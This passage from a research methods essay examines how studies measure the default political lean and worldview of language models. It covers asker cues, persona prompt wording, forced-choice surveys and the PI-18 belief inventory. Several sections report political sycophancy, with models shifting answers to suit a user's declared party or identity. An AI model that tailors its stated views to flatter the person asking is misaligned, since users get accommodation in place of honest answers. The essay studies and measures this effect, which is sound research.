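Strong evidence shows that models adapt to a person who declares a partisan identity. The effect was large, appeared in all six models and persisted in three further runs. The claim about the default lean is harder to support, because it concerns how models respond to a person the prompt doesn't describe.

The models' guesses are weak evidence that assumptions about the asker explain the default lean. A model with no information about the asker may assume that the asker wants the answer it would give anyway. In that case, the 75% figure would measure the default lean again rather than explain it. The models also placed the default asker at 3.9 on average on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), which is almost exactly in the middle, and a centrist asker gives them no reason to answer as a Democrat would.

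Törnberg and Schimmel also rely on a correlation of 0.80, across the six models, between the size of the default left lean and the movement to the right under the conservative cue. They argue that if the models had a fixed ideology, the most left-leaning ones should move least, so the opposite pattern is a sign of accommodation. They acknowledge that a "ceiling-and-floor account" also predicts this pattern. If the conservative cue brings every model to about the same place, the models that start furthest left move furthest. If the endpoints were identical, the correlation would be exactly 1, regardless of why the models started where they did.

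The default answers also enter both of the quantities being correlated. Let B be a model's default distance from Democrats and C its distance from them under the conservative cue. Its left lean is then −B, and its movement to the right is C − B. Even if C had nothing to do with B, lean and movement would correlate at

r = σ_B / √(σ_B² + σ_C²)

where σ_B and σ_C are the standard deviations of B and C across the models. Törnberg and Schimmel published both distances for the 30 most partisan questions. Those values give a correlation of 0.83, of which the shared default would produce about 0.57 by itself. Without GPT-5, the correlation drops to 0.60. A sample of six models is also tiny: the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.80 runs from about −0.03 to 0.98. The correlation therefore can't show why the default answers lean left.

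Their finding that models move eight times further right than left has similar problems. The ratio comes from dividing an average movement of 0.081 towards Republicans by one of 0.010 towards Democrats, and a ratio with such a small denominator is unstable. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs, the movement towards Democrats was zero.

The distance measure also hides some movement to the left. Suppose that 40% of Democrats choose the leftmost of four options, 40% the next one and 20% the third. A model that gives the second answer is 0.6 steps from a Democrat on average. If it moves to the leftmost answer, the distance rises to 0.8 steps, so the move counts as one away from Democrats. Even so, the progressive cue raised the share of answers closer to Democrats by very roughly half of the gap between the default share and 100%, so the model did respond to the cue.

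Other studies don't find that models generally accommodate conservatives. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), simulated users argued with models about political propositions. Models adopted the conservative side in 37.0% of cases when a left-wing user defended it and in 10.8% when a radical-right user did. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) reports that GPT 5.4 mini moved towards users who favoured more immigration and stayed close to neutral with users who wanted less. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, which scored written commentary from −10 (left) to +10 (right), a label describing the user moved the most responsive models up to 9 points right and 7 points left. Whether models adapt more readily to the left or the right seems to depend on the task and the measure.

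A small test with non-partisan askers gives more direct evidence about the default. Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the 30 most partisan questions, describing the asker as an ordinary American answering a survey, a student doing civics homework, or a retiree filling in a postal survey. If the default lean came largely from the model imagining an academic asker, the retiree should have removed much of it. The average distance from Democrats rose by only 0.032 for the retiree and 0.035 for the ordinary American, and fell by 0.008 for the student, compared with a rise of 0.469 for the conservative Republican.

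With the ordinary American as the asker, GPT-5's distance from Democrats rose from 0.172 to 0.315, which accounts for about two thirds of the average change across the six models. DeepSeek-R1 moved slightly the other way. The three askers also differ from a researcher in purpose as well as identity, since each seems to want help filling in a form. Still, the test suggests that most of the default lean remains when the asker is an ordinary person, at least in the five models other than GPT-5.

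Later papers use the finding without disputing it. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) builds on it, and Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Framing the Narrative* as evidence that a model's political position depends on context. Their own experiment covered newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Biographies that called the user liberal or conservative moved answers in opposite directions from a baseline without a biography, with a gap of 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale. Race, gender, age and education had little effect.

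Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also found that a question's wording can act as a cue about who is asking. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model took in 16.9% of pairs for models with downloadable weights and 4.2% for closed ones. Leaving the system prompt empty does not remove cues in the question's wording.

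### "You are a conservative" and "I am a conservative"

An asker effect does less damage to a persona shift than to a comparison with real people. With D, P and H as before (the default's answer, the persona's and the real people's average), let a be the effect of whoever the model thinks is asking. If a is the same with and without the persona, then

(D + a) − (P + a) = D − P

and the asker drops out. In (D + a) − H, it stays.

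*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* offers some support for treating a as constant. In the five models that were also assigned a persona, the persona had a large effect on the model's stance but little effect on how far a user could shift it. Interactions between persona and user explained at most 4.2% of the variation in stance. But the prompts described those users explicitly. Without a description, the persona might change the model's guess about who is asking, since a retired farmer and an AI assistant would expect questions from different people.

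Studies that mix the two kinds of prompt have a worse problem, because a user's statement such as "I am a conservative" can produce a shift that looks like the effect of a persona. Kunkel and colleagues tested both forms on three models, using 17 statements from a German survey of environmental awareness. The statements give two scores from 0 to 10, one for concern about the environment and one for views on environmental problems. They tested six professional roles in both forms, as in "You are the CFO of a large corporation" and "I am the CFO of a large corporation". They then plotted the two scores as a point on a plane and measured how far each role moved the point from the baseline.

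| Model | Average shift, "You are …" | Average shift, "I am …" | Distance between the two forms' average positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 2.03 | 1.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 | 0.26 |

Describing the user moved GPT-5.2 a little more than half as far as assigning it a role did, and moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 further. A shift of one or two points therefore doesn't prove that a model has taken on a persona, because it may only be accommodating a user who fits that description.

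The last column can't establish Kunkel and colleagues' conclusion that prompt form affects GPT-5.2 least, because the measure averages all six roles before comparing the forms. The CFO and environmental campaigner roles shift the model's position in opposite directions, so their shifts partly cancel. Two forms could have the same average position even if one moved every role a long way and the other moved none. The measure should compute the distance for each role, then average those distances.

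Their default condition also contained a cue about the asker. Every prompt included the line "I live in a two-person household in a large German city", to be used if relevant. Some questions, such as how large the user's home should be, need this information. Statements about economic growth or climate policy don't, but the line still identifies the user as a city-dweller.

A cue's position in the prompt can matter as well as its wording. *Position is Power* (2025) gives an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to describe heterosexual people. The answer presented heterosexuality as part of God's design when the system prompt included "You are talking to a Christian", but it was secular when the user's message included "I am a Christian" instead.

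Testing a model with one kind of cue about the user can't replace testing it with another. Across the 13 models in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, those that moved most in response to a label for the user tended to move least in response to an opinion the user stated (rank correlation −0.76). Kimi-K2.5 was among the models that followed labels most readily, but it moved away from stated opinions, about half as far as the most responsive model moved towards them.

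### Memory in the finished product

Real users seldom state their party, but a chatbot with memory may infer it from earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University, reports how much difference this made for 160 users in five US states with competitive Senate races, in the last days before the November 2026 midterms. A browser extension sent questions about candidates, policies and local news through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

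Two AI judges scored the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without knowing which ones had used memory. ChatGPT's answers vary from run to run, so the researchers took the gap between answers with different settings and subtracted the usual gap between two answers with the same setting. Like the control paraphrases, the repeated runs provide a noise floor.

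Memory added 0.12 standard deviations to the difference in slant, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. It moved answers an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's side, though individual answers could move much further. One answer to a Michigan Democrat went from 0 to −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate, but the judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

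These figures are preliminary and come from a task meant to inform voters, so they can't be compared directly with those of Törnberg and Schimmel. They do suggest that what ChatGPT learns about a user in normal use has a far weaker effect than stating a party affiliation before a survey question. The answers without memory aren't a pure default either, because the Algorithms+Elections Project notes that models can often still see the user's full name and approximate location when memory is off.

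A study of a consumer product needs accounts without a history. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, the researchers opened three new ChatGPT accounts, one for each of two political personas and a third, with memory off, for the default answers. They started a new chat each time.

### What to record

Another team can reproduce a default condition only if the report of the study contains:

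- the exact version of the model, the dates, and whether the questions went through the API, another company's gateway or a consumer app
- every word the model received, in the original language, with the system prompt and the user's message marked as such (and an empty system prompt marked as empty)
- for a consumer app, the state of memory and custom instructions, the age of the account, and the name and location attached to it
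- the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, along with the number of runs and whether each question had its own conversation
- the control paraphrases and the spread of their results
- the default answers again under two opposed asker cues and at least one non-partisan one
- the number of missing answers in each condition, and the rule for retrying or excluding them.

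Missing answers can distort a baseline. Törnberg and Schimmel excluded the 5.5% to 6.8% of responses that they couldn't parse. In the experiment by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of the prompts with a biography, and failed more often when the user was conservative. Averaging the remaining answers would have underrepresented conservative users, so the researchers left the model out of that analysis. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* also separates declining to answer from answering without taking a position. A researcher could easily code the second as a 3 on a five-point scale, which would make the default voice look moderate on questions where it had expressed no view.

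## Writing the personas

A persona prompt should differ from the default condition only in the identity it assigns. This is hard because the words that describe a person also set a tone and hint at opinions, and they can turn the persona into a caricature.

### One attribute or many

A persona with a single attribute gives the simplest comparison, since any shift beyond the noise floor must come from that attribute or its wording. *The Hidden Bias* (Löhr, Yuan and Färber, 2026) gave eight models single-attribute personas and scored their answers to the Political Compass from −1 (left) to 1 (right) on the economic axis. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored −0.81 by default and moved 0.61 to the right as a "person of white ethnicity", while Llama 3.3's score didn't change when it was assigned the persona of a "man".

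Neither result is easy to interpret. Few white people would introduce themselves as "a person of white ethnicity", so the phrase may lead the model to portray someone unusually preoccupied with race. Each prompt also contained the whole questionnaire, so one early answer could have influenced the rest. Llama's zero could mean that its default answers already match how it portrays a man, or that gender hardly affects its answers. The "woman" persona shifted its answers by only 0.08, which favours the second explanation.

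A persona with a single attribute also leaves the model to fill in everything else about the person, and even an occupation can imply a political outlook. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) found that personas connected with history answered further left than a model's average persona, while those connected with business answered further right on economics.

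Describing the person more fully leaves the model less to guess but makes it harder to tell which fact caused a shift in its answers. Writing personas in pairs that differ in one fact, such as a retired farmer who goes to church and one who doesn't, solves this problem. Political party needs particular care. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared models' answers with those of real survey respondents and found that the models relied heavily on the respondent's party and much less on other characteristics. A persona that names a party may therefore reveal little beyond the model's idea of that party.

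### Labels, names and interviews

A prompt can indicate a person's group with an explicit description ("a Hispanic woman"), a form-like label ("a person of gender 'female'"), or a name ("Ms. Garcia"). It can assign the role directly ("You are…"), ask the model to think of such a person, or present an interview in which the respondent has already given their gender and ethnicity. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* tested all nine combinations. Five open models wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles as members of 15 groups, which combined five ethnic categories with three genders.

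The researchers counted the words that set each group's texts apart from those of white people or men, as Cheng and colleagues had done, and calculated the standard deviation of this count across groups. A large standard deviation means the model gives some groups a much more distinctive vocabulary than others. The table shows the standard deviation their regression predicts for self-descriptions with a direct, explicit prompt such as "You are a Hispanic woman", and how much it changes when the prompt uses a name or an interview instead.

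| Model | Direct, explicit prompt | Change with a name | Change with an interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.3 | −5.9 | −5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2 | −3.2 | −2.9 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 12.7 | −7.3 | −4.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 6.9 | −3.5 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 24.7 | −11.4 | −10.0 |

Using a name reduced the spread by 41% to 57%, and using an interview reduced it by 37% to 40%. Asking the model to think of a person made almost no difference. Explicit labels also caused Gemma to switch languages. It wrote 36.5% of its Hispanic self-descriptions in a language other than English when given a direct prompt in English, but always wrote in English in the interview format.

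A portrayal can use less distinctive vocabulary without being more accurate. If a model failed to recognise a name as Hispanic, its self-descriptions would contain no stereotypes about Hispanic people and would score very well on this measure. The survey results suggest that using names improves accuracy less than the word counts imply. On 100 questions from the Pew Research Center, OLMo-2-7B came closest to the real answers of the eight groups for which data existed. Its average distance from them was 0.14 with either a direct label or a name, compared with 0.25 for random answers. Only an interview that stated the person's gender and ethnicity reduced the distance, to 0.12. Names can also mislead a model. Some surnames common among Black Americans produced French characters, including a Mr. Jeanbaptiste from Paris.

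For a persona probe, it is better to state the attributes and keep names for a follow-up test. If a shift appears with a stated attribute but not with several suitable names, the attribute's wording may have caused it, or the model may not have recognised the names.

The language of the questions is a less suitable cue. Löhr and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini moved 0.26 to the right on economics when they gave it the persona of a "Czech speaking person" and questioned it in English, and 0.49 when they questioned it in Czech without a persona. But a question in Czech also suggests that the person asking is Czech, so it is an asker cue, and the translation may have changed some answers.

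A direct prompt is the better main condition because the researcher can get the matching default by deleting "You are a retired farmer" and leaving everything else unchanged. The interview format did best in the survey test, but it has no matching default, because the model would still be answering as a human interviewee without the personal details. An interview is a good second version for any persona whose answers look like a caricature.

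### What a political label does

Bernardelle and colleagues tested explicit political labels on 200,000 short descriptions from PersonaHub, a public collection of synthetic personas that includes "a Sri Lankan national-level coach of athletics". Seven open models responded to the 62 statements of the Political Compass as each persona. They then did so twice more, once with "right leaning authoritarian" added to the start of each description and once with "left leaning libertarian".

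For every model, most personas without a label landed in the quiz's left-libertarian quadrant. The next table shows how far each label moved the average persona from its unlabelled position. The quiz's axes run from −10 to 10, and positive numbers mean a move to the right or towards authoritarianism.

| Model | Right label, economic | Right label, social | Left label, economic | Left label, social |
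|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +1.42 | +2.66 | +0.68 | −1.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Zephyr-7B | +1.82 | +1.83 | +1.12 | −1.09 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +5.20 | +6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

The right label moved all seven models in the intended direction on both axes. It moved the three large models about three to four times as far on the social axis as the left label did. GPT-5.1 showed a similar imbalance in a small test with 100 personas.

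It is tempting to conclude that the models start on the left and so have less room to move that way. Let b be a model's average position on one axis without a label, and let R and L be its positions with the right and left labels. The two shifts add up to

(R − b) + (L − b) = (R + L) − 2b

For Qwen2.5-72B on the economic axis, the sum is 5.55 − 1.77 = 3.78. If the two labelled positions are equally far from the centre, then R + L = 0 and b = −1.89, which is left of centre. But b could also be 0 if the model's right-authoritarian is 3.78 points further from the centre than its left-libertarian. The unequal response alone doesn't show whether the model starts left of centre or exaggerates its portrayal of the right.

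Even a correct value for b would describe the average of 200,000 synthetic personas, and the model's default may differ from that average. Bernardelle and colleagues also ran the quiz without a persona, and that result is the direct evidence about the default. The labels do show that the large models can give strongly right-wing answers when prompted to, so a left-leaning default can't be explained by the models being unable to answer differently.

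The left label moved three of the four small models right on economics, and it moved Qwen2.5-7B further right than the right label did. A likely reason, which the study didn't test, is the word "libertarian". The Political Compass uses it for social freedom, while in American politics it usually suggests free markets. "Authoritarian" causes a different problem, because people mostly apply it to their opponents. A persona that describes itself that way is likely to be a caricature.

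Some of these shifts are also no larger than the effect of rewording the instruction. Bernardelle and colleagues tried three other wordings, including a plain "You are…", on 20,000 of the unlabelled personas. On the social axis, rewording moved Mistral-7B's average position by 1.51 points, more than the left label did. It moved Qwen2.5-72B's by only 0.31 points, compared with 2.35 for the left label. A study therefore needs to reword its persona prompts as well as its default prompt, as the control paraphrases do.

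### How much of a life to describe

In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) tested whether longer persona descriptions produce a more individual voice, using 20 fictional people, seven models and 100 open-ended questions taken from real conversations with chatbots. The shortest persona was one sentence about an occupation, such as "You are an elementary school teacher". Longer versions added a name and basic demographics, then details such as income, religion and politics, and finally a life story of about 150 words. For comparison, the models also answered as "a helpful assistant".

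Yao used another model to extract the separate opinions in each answer, then measured how far apart they were in meaning. The sentence about an occupation produced most of the gain in variety. Its effect size was at least 0.62 in every model, so if there were no ties, opinions became more varied on at least 81 of the 100 questions. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location made opinions less varied in three models. The next set of details changed almost nothing, and the life story increased variety modestly.

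Human judges made 84 comparisons covering 42 pairs of answers from the two shortest personas. They found the occupation-only answer broader in 38.1% of cases and the more detailed persona's answer broader in 28.6%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Adding more personas increased the variety of opinions more than adding detail to each persona. When Yao divided the 20 personas into four groups, 59% to 82% of the kinds of opinion found in one group were missing from another. When the answers given without a persona were randomly split in half, about 30% of the kinds of opinion in one half were missing from the other, although smaller groups will miss more opinions by chance.

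These results don't show that short personas are accurate, since varied opinions can still be wrong. But too little variety is a sign of persona collapse, and longer biographies don't reliably fix it. A researcher with a fixed budget will probably learn more about the default by comparing it with 40 short personas than with ten long ones. Extra facts are worth including if they distinguish two personas in a pair or match a persona to real survey respondents.

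### Who makes up the details

Researchers often have a model write long personas, which can introduce the model's own assumptions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, measured this effect with about a million personas and six open models. The simplest personas contained only age, sex, race and state, drawn from US census data. In the next version, a model chose education, occupation and similar facts from census categories. A third version added invented tastes and political views, and the most elaborate was a free-form description.

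Li and colleagues then had the personas vote in the American presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the personas and simulated their votes, the plain census personas came closest to the real results. The vote moved towards the Democrats as the amount of invented detail grew, and with free-form descriptions the Democrats won every state in 2024. The simulated votes for 2016 and 2020 also moved towards the Democrats as detail was added.

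The invented lives were also unusually happy. Words such as "proud", "love", "family" and "community" were common in them, and signs of hardship were rare. Li and colleagues suggest that this cheerful, emotional tone helps explain the skewed results. Where the model chose the personas' political views, the results may be skewed simply because it invented too many Democrats. The personas with more invented detail were also longer, so the experiment can't show whether equally long descriptions of real people would cause the same drift.

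Leaving details out doesn't remove the model's assumptions, because it still has to answer as someone. Let F be the facts in a short persona and z one possible set of further details. A perfectly consistent model would satisfy

P(answer | F) = Σ_z P(answer | F, z) · P(z | F)

The left side is the probability of an answer given the short persona. The right side averages that probability over all the fuller biographies the model might write for the same person, weighted by how likely it is to write each one. If the model were consistent, the short personas and the biographies would produce roughly the same election results. They didn't, so the biographies the model writes must differ from those implied by its answers to the short personas. The drift also appeared when one model wrote the personas and another voted, which suggests that the slant is in the written details.

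When the model being tested also writes the personas, they can resemble its default. Suppose a model turns "a 58-year-old man in Wyoming" into a proud grandfather who loves his diverse community. The persona's answers may then be close to the model's default answers because the same model supplied the outlook behind both. The direction of the error also varies by model. Li and colleagues found that one model, Yi-34B, leaned strongly to the right, so a researcher can't correct every model's personas by the same amount.

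The safest source of details for a persona is a real survey respondent, because that combination of age, job, education and religion is known to occur. Biographies written by the model are still worth collecting as a separate test of its default worldview, because they show how the model depicts an ordinary life. A researcher could compare the incomes, illnesses and divorces in them with official statistics.

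### The order of the facts

The order of the facts in a persona can change the model's answers, even when the facts are accurate. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the profiles of 200 people from a large American election survey and asked it for their views on 30 policies. They repeated this 100 times, each time shuffling the demographic and ideological facts without changing any wording. Support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. The highest and lowest results were at least ten percentage points apart on 13 of the 30 policies, and the smallest gap on any policy was 5.9 points.

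These gaps are between the two most extreme of 100 runs. The standard deviation was about 2 points on a typical policy, so two randomly chosen orders would usually differ by only 2 or 3 points. The figures also don't include repeated runs with the facts in a fixed order, so run-to-run variation could explain part of the spread. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones may be steadier. Still, a study that uses one order throughout can't detect an order effect, and it takes little effort to shuffle the facts in each run and report the spread.

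### One persona, written badly and then well

Suppose a researcher wants to compare the default answer about poverty with that of an older, religious man in a farming area. A poor prompt might read:

> Imagine Earl, a right-wing authoritarian farmer from Kansas. Earl is a proud, hard-working man who loves his family, trusts in God and has no time for big-city elites. Why would Earl say some people are poor?

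A better one would be:

> You are a 67-year-old man, a retired wheat farmer in western Kansas. You are married, you finished high school, and you go to a Methodist church most Sundays.
>
> What is the main reason that some people in this country are poor?

The question now has the same wording as in the default condition, and deleting the first paragraph leaves the default prompt. The original prompt asked for a prediction about Earl, which is a different task from answering the question.

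The persona no longer includes "right-wing authoritarian" because the phrase supplies the politics the researcher wants to observe, and Earl would be unlikely to describe himself that way. If the study is about ideology, the persona can use survey wording, such as "You describe yourself as conservative".

"Hard-working" and "no time for big-city elites" come close to specifying the persona's answer. A persona described as hard-working may well blame poverty on laziness, and that shift would be due more to the adjective than to farming, age or religion. "Proud" and "loves his family" are the kind of warm filler that Li and colleagues found in model-written personas. They apply to people of every political outlook, so they don't help identify this persona's.

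The new version also drops the name "Earl", which suggests an age, race and region without specifying any of them. It states the age and place but omits race. If race matters to the study, this prompt and the prompts for the comparison personas should all state it.

The persona mentions churchgoing instead of "trusts in God" because surveys measure churchgoing, so the researcher can look for real people who match the persona. Ideally, all of the persona's facts would come from one real person's survey record.

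The researcher should then write a second version that changes only the last fact, to "you don't go to church". If the model gives much the same answer about poverty with both versions, and both answers differ from its default, churchgoing probably isn't the cause of the shift. The researcher would next vary his age, his schooling and the farm.

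## Choosing the questions: questionnaires and free writing

A persona shift can be measured only on subjects that the questions cover. Asking the churchgoing farmer about tax rates will show which side he takes in a partisan dispute, but not whether he thinks the world is safe or that things happen for a reason.

Researchers mostly choose among four kinds of material. Political tests measure positions on issues that divide left from right. Values surveys cover social and cultural priorities, such as religion and family, and usually come with answers from real people. Inventories of basic beliefs cover views of what the world in general is like. In free writing, such as a story or a description, the model selects what to mention, so the text can contain assumptions that no questionnaire covers.

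### What a forced choice changes

The Political Compass has no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given the quiz to language models, ten of which used prompts meant to force the model to pick one of the four answers. They then gave the quiz's 62 statements to ten models, listing the four options but not telling the models to pick one. Four of the models, including three versions of GPT, gave no usable answers. The highest rate of usable answers was 75.8%, from a version of Mistral 7B.

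Two of the researchers read 100 of the unusable replies. The model disclaimed any opinion in 95 of them, but 63 set out arguments for both sides, 22 argued for one side, and only 6 were refusals. A reply that disclaims any opinion and then argues for one side is good evidence about a default voice, but a study that accepts only the four listed answers discards it.

Pressure to choose an option affected the models differently. In the strongest prompts, the user would lose their job, or their grandmother would die, unless the model picked an option. Both versions of GPT-4 still gave few or no usable answers. The Llama 2 models followed a plain instruction to choose but stopped doing so when the prompt added consequences. A persona may also act as pressure, because a model playing a farmer has no reason to reply that an AI can't hold opinions. If the model answers every question in persona but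 only a quarter of them by default, the two averages cover different sets of questions.

Röttger and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B writing tasks, such as a blog post expressing an opinion on one of the statements. The prompt still demanded a clear stance, so only the format changed. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements when it chose from the list but mostly disagreed with them when it wrote. Mistral 7B did the same on 23 statements. Neither model changed from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement.

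They describe the written answers as generally further right and more libertarian, but a habit of agreeing with whatever statement appears above a list of options could produce the same pattern. A model that drops this habit when it writes will move right on each left-wing statement it stops agreeing with and left on each right-wing one, so the overall direction depends on the wording of the statements. Röttger and colleagues recount that when another team negated the statements in 2023, GPT-3.5 came out much closer to the centre. A model with a fixed opinion should get the same score either way, so a questionnaire for a persona probe should include both positive and negative versions of its claims.

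Researchers have kept using forced choice, partly because it takes little compute. Bernardelle and colleagues defend it for persona studies with millions of answers, where generating longer replies would be impractical. They also cite a finding that models lean the same way on a variety of political tests, but this doesn't show that a model's writing leans that way too. Barmettler's models looked progressive on a survey but more centrist when they voted on referendums, so the result can depend on the task.

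A single political score also hides how the answers fit together. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that political scientists define ideology by the pattern of someone's positions, not their distance from a neutral point. An average near the centre could come from moderate answers or from a mix of strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing ones.

### Surveys that people have already answered

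The World Values Survey has a large advantage over the Political Compass because representative samples of people in many countries have already answered it. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) notes that *The Economist* published an analysis in June 2026 of how 25 frontier models answered the survey. The analysis was headlined "AI models' values are very different from most people's".

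*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) used the same survey and a questionnaire about moral principles to compare ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people in the two countries. It concluded that American values persist in the Chinese models. But the comparison includes only two countries, so a model that comes out closer to Americans than to Chinese people may still be unlike both, and unlike most people elsewhere.

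In a persona probe, a survey like this supplies H, the real group's average. But the models' training text may include the questions and the published results. Rewording the questions is a partial check for this.

### How good, safe, enticing and alive the world is

Lopez-Sola and colleagues wanted to reach beliefs more basic than opinions about society, so they used the PI-18, an inventory of 18 statements about the world in general, such as "Most things in life are kind of boring". Respondents pick one of six answers, from "strongly disagree" (0) to "strongly agree" (5), and the scoring reverses the negative statements so that a high score always means a favourable view. The *Safe* scale has six statements, *Enticing* (whether the world is beautiful and interesting) has seven, and *Alive* (whether events have a purpose) has five. *Good* combines all the *Safe* and *Enticing* statements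 with two from *Alive*, so its score isn't independent of the other three.

Eight models from six companies responded to each statement ten times, in separate conversations with no system prompt. As a group, they scored below the average of 5,171 adults on all four scales, with the largest gap on *Alive* and the smallest on *Enticing*. But Claude Opus 5 came close to the human average on *Good*, *Safe* and *Enticing*, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached it on *Enticing*. GPT-4.1 nano rated the world least good and least safe.

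The wording of the statements doesn't explain the result. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues paraphrased all 18, the scale averages correlated at 0.99 with the originals and differed by 0.15 points on average. The adult sample is a weaker part of the comparison because it consisted of volunteers, mostly English speakers in the United States.

A habit of agreeing or disagreeing could also affect the scores, because the scales contain different numbers of negative statements. The table shows the human results next to the scores that two careless respondents would get, one who answers "agree" to everything and one who answers "disagree". The human range covers one standard deviation on either side of the average.

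| Scale | Human average | Human range | Always "agree" | Always "disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3.35 | 2.62–4.08 | 2.6 or 2.8 | 2.2 or 2.4 |
| Safe | 2.88 | 1.97–3.79 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Enticing | 3.83 | 3.06–4.60 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Alive | 3.01 | 1.86–4.16 | 3.4 | 1.6 |

(*Good* has two possible values because they depend on which two *Alive* statements it includes.)

A model that disagreed with every sweeping statement would score low on *Alive*, as the eight models did. But it would differ from people even more on *Enticing*, where the eight models came closest to people's scores. So a general habit of disagreeing can't be the whole explanation.

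Two of the five statements on *Alive* are about the respondent, including "The universe needs me for something important". A model's disagreement with these could reflect its assumptions about itself rather than about the universe, so the gap on *Alive*, the largest of the four, is also the hardest to interpret.

### Before and after post-training

To find out why the models scored low, Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the PI-18 to the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B. Three of the base model's four scores fell inside the human range, and the fourth, *Enticing*, was slightly below it. The post-trained model had about the same *Enticing* score, but its other three scores were significantly lower than the base model's and close to those of the other eight models. The researchers suggest that a model trained to anticipate harm in users' requests may come to represent the world as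 more dangerous, though one pair of models can't show which part of the training is responsible.

A respondent who always answered "agree" would get roughly the same scores as the base model, which are inside the human range on *Safe* and *Alive*, near its lower edge on *Good*, and below it on *Enticing*. A base model with no settled view could therefore look human by accident, and its answers did vary more from run to run than the post-trained model's. Averaging the positive and negative statements separately would settle whether this happened, because a respondent with a favourable view of the world agrees with the positive statements and disagrees with the negative ones.

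The comparison is better evidence that the post-trained Llama has a bleak default worldview than that its base model had a human one. Agreeing with every statement on the *Safe* scale gives a score of 2.5, as does disagreeing with every statement. The post-trained model scored below the human range, which starts at 1.97, so it must have rated the world as dangerous on at least some of the statements.

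### A survey of 119 positions

The same eight models took a longer survey based on the work of the psychologist Mark Koltko-Rivera. Its 42 questions cover human nature, knowledge, morality, society and the universe, and offer 119 possible answers in all. Lopez-Sola and colleagues asked every question ten times, reshuffling the answers, and recorded how often each model chose each one.

On 53 of the 119 positions, every model responded the same way every time. That count overstates the agreement, because when all the models pick the same one of four options, the three they reject also count as agreement. The models all described human nature as complex, people as equal and interdependent, political and economic systems as unjust, and life as worth affirming. They disagreed most about whether morality has a source beyond humans, whether tradition is a source of knowledge, and whether the community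 should come before the individual. Only the two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, put the community first.

Nobody has collected human answers to this version of the survey, so a unanimous answer may be one that most people would give too. Some questions also leave little choice. One asks whether people with fundamentally different values "are to be tolerated" or "are to be punished or changed". Another offers only three descriptions of political and economic systems: generally fair, systematically unfair or essentially arbitrary. A model might well describe a mixture in open conversation, as the default answer about poverty did.

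The default condition wasn't empty for this survey either. Lopez-Sola and colleagues call it the condition without a system prompt, but every question came with a system prompt that began "You are responding to a philosophical survey". Models already tend to respond to a bare multiple-choice question as if a researcher had asked it, and announcing a survey can only strengthen that tendency.

### Four identities and a contemplative prompt

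Lopez-Sola and colleagues then assigned the models four identities, one sentence each: an AI agent, a philosopher, a tax accountant, and a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. The AI agent and philosopher identities had no measurable effect on any of the four scales of basic beliefs, and the two accountant identities had small effects. When playing the accountant who helps clients evade taxes, the models rated the world as less good and less safe but more alive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to play that role, so this result comes from seven models.

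The personas' positions shifted more on the longer survey. The AI agent and the philosopher changed the fewest positions, the ordinary accountant changed more, and the tax-evading accountant changed the most. The philosopher moved towards a spiritual view of reality, the ordinary accountant moved towards hierarchical authority, and both accountants moved towards putting human needs before the rest of nature.

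Lopez-Sola and colleagues conclude that the basic beliefs behave more like stable dispositions, while the survey positions depend more on the role. The scoring could produce much of this difference by itself. If a model is almost evenly divided between two options, a slight push can make it choose one eight times out of ten instead of five, which looks like a large shift. The PI-18 averages several six-point ratings, so the same push might change one answer from "slightly disagree" to "slightly agree" and move the scale by a fraction of a point. The most affected of 119 positions will also tend to show a bigger change than the most affected of four scales. A fair comparison would put the basic beliefs and the survey positions in the same format.

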